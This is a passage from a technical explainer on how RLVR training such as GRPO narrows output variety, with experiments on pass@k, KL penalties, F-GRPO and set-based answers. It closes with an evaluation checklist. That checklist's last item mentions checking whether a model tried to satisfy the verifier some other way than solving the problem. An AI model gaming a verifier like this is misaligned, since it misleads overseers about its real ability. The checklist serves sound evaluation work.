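| Filtered model | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.69 |

The filtered model is the starting model restricted to valid outputs. It doubles the probability of each valid output, so their proportions stay the same. Expected reward can't distinguish this model from the policy that always writes output 1, since both have an expected reward of 1.

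Cross-entropy can distinguish them if the training examples are varied. Suppose the examples contain the three valid outputs in the proportions 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. A model that matches these proportions has an average loss of 1.05. A model that puts 98% on output 2 and 1% on each of the others has a loss of 2.59, and the loss grows without limit as those small probabilities approach zero. But covering several answers lowers the loss only if those answers appear in the examples, so if every problem comes with a single reference solution, cross-entropy also pushes the model towards one output.

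A KL penalty breaks the tie between fully valid policies, because its best policy multiplies starting probabilities by exp(reward/β), which is the same for every valid output. If s is the starting success rate, the new one is

s × exp(1/β) ÷ (1 − s + s × exp(1/β))

With s = 0.5 and β = 0.5, the success rate is 88%, and the three valid outputs have probabilities of 0.18, 0.39 and 0.32. With β = 0.1, the success rate is above 99.99% and the policy is almost exactly the filtered model. The same β can have very different effects on models with different starting success rates. With β = 0.5, a starting rate of 1% would rise only to 7%.

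As β shrinks towards zero, the best policy approaches the filtered model, but when β is exactly zero, the filtered model scores no higher than any other policy that always answers correctly. If a team leaves out the KL penalty, the model can therefore lose the other correct answers without scoring lower on the objective.

### When the model can't represent the filtered version

Writing every correct answer in the right proportions is much harder for a language model than writing one memorized answer, and some models can't do it at all. Training can then only produce an imperfect policy, and when β is small, it mainly favors policies with higher success rates.

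Dymetman compares two such policies for the five outputs. One produces valid outputs 93% of the time and stays close to the filtered proportions. The other produces valid outputs 98% of the time but puts 0.88 of its probability on output 3. The second policy's reward is 0.05 higher and its KL divergence is about 0.78 higher, so it scores higher on the objective when β is below about 0.064.

In a slightly larger example, a model writes three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and the output is valid if the first and last tokens match. Its choice of last token depends only on the middle one, so it can't represent the filtered model. At β = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222, which the model can produce by repeating its first token. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. The filtered model gives about 49% to the six valid sequences whose tokens aren't all the same.

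The objective, which Dymetman blames for this collapse, explains only part of it. Keeping 000, 111 and 222 in their original proportions would also be fully valid, and would have a lower KL divergence than writing 000 every time. It would therefore score better on the objective, so the final step of the collapse, from three sequences to one, must come from the optimizer getting stuck. Dymetman found a similar problem in a model that could represent the filtered version. That model still collapsed when trained with a very small β from the start, but collapsed much less when training began from a solution found with a moderate β.

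Keeping more variety would also have meant fewer valid outputs. The three-token policy that best covers the filtered model, measured by cross-entropy on that model's outputs, is valid only about 39% of the time, barely above the starting 35%. A designer who needs valid outputs might reasonably choose the narrower policy.

### Better with one try, worse with many

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported that models trained with RLVR beat their starting models when each had one try at a problem (pass@1), but that the starting models overtook them when both had many tries. They interpreted this to mean that RLVR makes a model better at choosing among solutions it could already produce, without teaching it new ones.

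Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) later found the same pattern in *F-GRPO*, where they trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics using GRPO with eight rollouts per problem. Average pass@1 on mathematics benchmarks rose from 10.9% to 37.3%, while pass@256 fell from 70.5% to 64.1%. On benchmarks of other skills, pass@1 rose from 9.3% to 17.1% and pass@256 fell from 70.7% to 55.9%.

The pattern doesn't always hold. When Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, the starting model matched the trained one on the MATH benchmark at eight samples and beat it at 256, by 96.9% to 95.5%. On the 2025 AIME competition, the trained model led at every number of samples and finished at 50.0% against 46.7%, though AIME has only 30 problems, so that final gap is one problem. They also trained Qwen3-4B with its built-in reasoning mode switched off, which meant it started with a strong skill that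 didn't show in its answers. GRPO improved that model at every number of samples up to 64.

Pass@k also has a weakness as a measure of reasoning, because the verifier usually checks only the final answer. If faulty reasoning leads to the right number one time in a hundred, 256 samples will include at least one correct answer 92% of the time. Some of the starting model's apparent ability at large k may be guessing, and a trained model that guesses less would then score lower without having lost anything useful.

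### What the falling curve means

A model whose pass@256 has fallen may still have learned to solve new problems, because the score combines problems gained with problems lost. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training. The model learned to solve a noticeable share of the problems it couldn't solve in 256 tries at the start, but losses on other problems increasingly cancelled the gain.

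The same study trained on problems grouped by how many of eight rollouts succeeded. Training only on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the starting model's, while training on groups with more successes could lower it. The grouping presumably came from earlier rollouts, since GRPO learns nothing from a problem when all eight of its current rollouts fail. The result suggests that much of the damage comes from continuing to train on problems the model can already solve.

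*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that the losses in ability occur on problems the starting model rarely solves. Training can make the model settle on a common wrong approach before it has sampled the rare right one. The model has little ability to lose on problems it never solves.

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, makes the strongest claim, that every gain in pass@1 comes with a drop in pass@k. In Liu's mathematical model, a language model uses the same mix of approaches on every problem. Suppose 70% of problems need algebra, 30% need a diagram, and each approach always works on its own kind of problem. A model that uses algebra 60% of the time and a diagram otherwise has a pass@1 of 54% and a pass@16 of nearly 100%. If training raises the use of algebra to 95%, pass@1 rises to 68%, but pass@16 falls to 87% because the model now uses a diagram in only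 5% of its attempts.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the mix is the same for every problem. A real language model receives the problem first, so it can learn when to draw a diagram. Liu proves the opposite result for a model with a completely separate policy for each problem: exact updates never lower the success rate on any problem. Real models lie between these cases, because all their behaviour depends on shared weights but can still vary with the prompt.

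The theorem is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. It applies only if each approach is the only one, or nearly the only one, that works on some problems. If one approach is at least as good as the others on every problem, training can improve pass@1 without making any problem worse. Even when some problem gets worse, the average pass@k curves are guaranteed to cross only if the hardest problems depend on approaches with below-average success overall.

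The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that RLVR mainly improves selection on problems a model can already solve, but may produce new behaviour on problems near the limit of its ability. This fits the evidence better than either extreme. The survey also describes work in which imitating a stronger model raised pass@k, which makes sense because the stronger model supplies solutions the student would not have sampled.

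### Learning mainly from failures

Zhu and colleagues split the pass/fail signal in two. One version of training used only successful rollouts and made them more likely, while another used only failed rollouts and made them less likely. A third used both but gave successes a tenth of the weight. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in percent. AMC23 is another mathematics competition.

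| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 | AMC23, pass@1 | AMC23, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Successes at a tenth | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

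Training only on failures raised pass@1 nearly as much as GRPO did and never lowered pass@256, whereas training only on successes lowered pass@256 on all three benchmarks.

For example, suppose a model gives a common right answer a probability of 0.49, a rare right answer 0.01 and a wrong answer 0.50. Rewarding the common right answer when the model samples it lowers the rare answer's internal score in proportion to the rare answer's probability of 0.01, while penalizing a sampled wrong answer raises that score, also in proportion to that probability. Zhu and colleagues conclude that penalizing failures preserves variety because it redistributes the freed probability according to the model's existing preferences.

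That explanation is incomplete, because raising the probability of right answers is the same goal as lowering the probability of wrong ones, and the two kinds of training have the same effect on average. In the example, both raise the rare answer's score by an average of 0.005 per rollout. Training on failures does this through many small increases, while training on successes combines many small decreases with an occasional large increase when the model samples the rare answer. A group of eight rollouts misses that answer 92% of the time, so its probability may fall close to zero before the large increase comes. The difference between the two methods must therefore come from sampling, or from details such as using each batch of rollouts for several updates.

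Learning from failures also works only if the model already has good alternatives. *AGPO* (2026) notes that when the model is weak or the range of possible solutions is vast, ruling out wrong answers gives it too little information to find a right one.

### Giving solved problems less weight

Plyusov and colleagues calculate how often a group of rollouts changes the model without containing a rare correct solution. Suppose half of a model's rollouts on a problem succeed, and 2% of all its rollouts use a rare correct method. The group produces an update but misses the rare method 48% of the time with two rollouts, 84% with eight, 52% with 32, and 8% with 128. Very small groups often produce no update, and very large ones usually include the rare method, so medium-sized groups are the most likely to update the model without it.

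Their remedy, F-GRPO, multiplies every advantage in a group by (1 − success rate)^γ, usually with γ = 0.5. A group with one success in eight attempts keeps 94% of its weight, while a group with seven keeps 35%. The table compares F-GRPO with other ways of training Qwen2.5-7B, including DS-GRPO, an earlier method for reducing the loss of variety.

| Training | Mathematics, pass@1 | Mathematics, pass@256 | Other skills, pass@1 | Other skills, pass@256 |
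|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9 | 70.5 | 9.3 | 70.7 |
| GRPO, 2 rollouts | 36.2 | 75.0 | 18.0 | 67.3 |
| GRPO, 8 rollouts | 37.3 | 64.1 | 17.1 | 55.9 |
| GRPO, 32 rollouts | 39.2 | 70.1 | 17.7 | 61.7 |
| GRPO, 8 rollouts, smaller steps | 37.8 | 69.2 | 16.4 | 57.9 |
| GRPO, 8 rollouts, KL penalty | 37.2 | 72.0 | 19.4 | 60.0 |
| DS-GRPO, 8 rollouts | 37.7 | 73.8 | 17.9 | 68.3 |
| F-GRPO, 8 rollouts | 38.6 | 70.3 | 19.2 | 63.3 |

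F-GRPO improved pass@256 in all nine combinations of model and algorithm that Plyusov and colleagues tried, by an average of 3.9 points on mathematics and 4.1 on other skills. But on this model, it only returned pass@256 to its starting level in mathematics and left it 7.4 points below that level on other skills. Just lowering the learning rate recovered most of the loss in mathematics but little of the loss on other skills.

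Most surprisingly, GRPO with two rollouts scored only about a point lower on pass@1 in mathematics than GRPO with eight, and its pass@256 was higher than the starting model's. For someone who cares about variety, two rollouts are worth trying before adopting a new algorithm.

Loss of variety within each problem is also only part of the explanation. Plyusov and colleagues also trained a small model on mazes where only one path counted as correct. Pass@k still declined under GRPO, so the model must have been losing its ability to solve some mazes as it improved on others. F-GRPO with γ = 0.5 reached a pass@256 of 75.9% to 96.5%, depending on the group size, compared with 67.3% to 76.9% for GRPO.

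Another option is to use pass@k itself as the reward. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, start from the fact that a problem with success rate p has a pass@k of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Differentiating this gives the ordinary policy gradient multiplied by

k × (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹

For k = 8, the factor is 7.5 at a success rate of 1%, 3.8 at 10% and 0.06 at 50%. A problem therefore has almost no effect on training once the model solves it half the time, because eight tries will nearly always include a success.

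This shifts effort towards hard problems, as MaxRL does, but it doesn't reward different correct answers more than repeats of one. On any problem, a pass@k reward is highest when every sample succeeds, even if all the samples are identical. It can also give too little weight to problems on which the model is still unreliable. Thrampoulidis and colleagues describe an existing compromise that mixes pass@k advantages with ordinary ones and gives the ordinary ones more weight as the success rate rises.

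They also show that multiplying GRPO's update by 1 − p, which is what F-GRPO does when γ = 1, amounts to maximizing

arcsin(√p) + √(p(1 − p))

for large groups. The first term is half of GRPO's usual objective. The second is largest at a success rate of 50%, so it slows the push towards certainty without reversing it.

### Asking for several answers at once

A designer who wants several answers can have the model write them in one response and reward the whole set. For the train that is 10, 20 or 90 minutes late, the best pair of guesses is 10 and 20, which includes the true delay 75% of the time. Two independent samples from the best policy include the true delay only 57% of the time, because the samples are often the same.

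Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*. The reward was the number of correct answers in the set, with a separate reward for making them all different. When only one answer can be correct, the first reward is a pass@k reward for k different answers. They compared sets from this model with sets made by sampling repeatedly from a model trained to give one answer.

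| Task and training | Correct answers per set | Accuracy of one answer | Tokens per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, single answers | 0.62 | 50% | 1,191 |
| Diagnosis, single answers, then prompted for a set | 0.67 | 42% | 695 |
| Diagnosis, sets | 0.79 | 42% | 677 |
| Code, single answers | 0.98 | 29% | 512 |
| Code, single answers, then prompted for a set | 0.95 | 35% | 695 |
| Code, sets | 1.35 | 49% | 235 |

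On diagnosis, set training produced more correct answers but appeared to make the first one less accurate. However, asking for three diagnoses may itself lower accuracy, since the model trained on single answers also fell to 42% when asked for three (middle row).

The improvement in code is harder to interpret. The untrained model scored 34% when asked for a set of programs, while the model trained on single answers scored 29% on its own task. A stronger baseline might have narrowed the gap. The measure of variety for code is also generous, because it counts two programs as different if their syntax trees differ, even when they use the same algorithm.

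In another version, which extends RLCR, Puri and colleagues ask the model for a confidence with each answer and subtract the average squared error of those confidences from the reward. This version gave similar numbers of correct answers.

### Do graded rewards preserve more variety?

In theory, graded rewards can preserve less variety than pass/fail rewards, even though they distinguish more outputs. A graded reward that ranks correct answers scores one of them highest, while a pass/fail reward gives them all the same score.

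Suppose the three valid outputs in Dymetman's example earn 1, 0.95 and 0.9 instead of 1 each. With β = 0.1, the best policy is still varied, giving them 33%, 45% and 22%. With β = 0.01, it puts more than 98% on the first. With the pass/fail reward, the split would stay at 20%, 44% and 36% for both values of β. The designer may want this concentration if the small differences in score reflect real differences in quality, but if they reflect the judge's taste or the length of the output, the model loses variety without producing better outputs.

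A graded reward could still help pass@k by letting the model keep learning from hard problems when every rollout fails. But in the one direct comparison, the coding experiments by Li and colleagues, rewarding test pass rate slightly lowered pass@16. Pass@16 measures how many problems a model can solve in 16 tries, not how many different correct programs it can write.

The training algorithm can matter more than the number of reward values. When Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained models to speed up programs, they gave GRPO and TailRL the same graded reward, but only TailRL kept the model from settling on copies. Partial credit can't be relied on to produce variety, so a designer who wants it should build it into the objective or the sampling method.

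### What to test

Run these tests on both the starting model and the trained one, with the same problems, prompts and sampling settings.

1. **Pass@k curves.** Draw at least as many samples per problem as the largest k, and plot pass@k from one upwards. Also list which problems the model gained and lost, because the average can hide both. Repeat the sampling before calling a problem lost. A model that solves a problem 0.5% of the time will miss it in all 256 samples 28% of the time.

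2. **Calibration.** Ask for a confidence with each answer and compare it with how often the answers are right. Check whether the model gives higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones, and include questions that it can't answer from the information given.

3. **Skills outside the training task.** After mathematics training, test instruction following, factual questions and writing, and use more than one sample here too. In the experiment with eight rollouts, GRPO nearly doubled pass@1 on other skills while pass@256 dropped by almost 15 points.

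4. **Samples read by a person.** Pick problems at random and mix outputs from both models, so that the reader doesn't know which model wrote which. For outputs that passed, the reader should check whether the reasoning supports the answer and count how many different methods appear. Twenty correct solutions that differ only in wording are one method. For outputs that failed, the reader should note whether the model made an honest attempt, gave up or tried to satisfy the verifier some other way.
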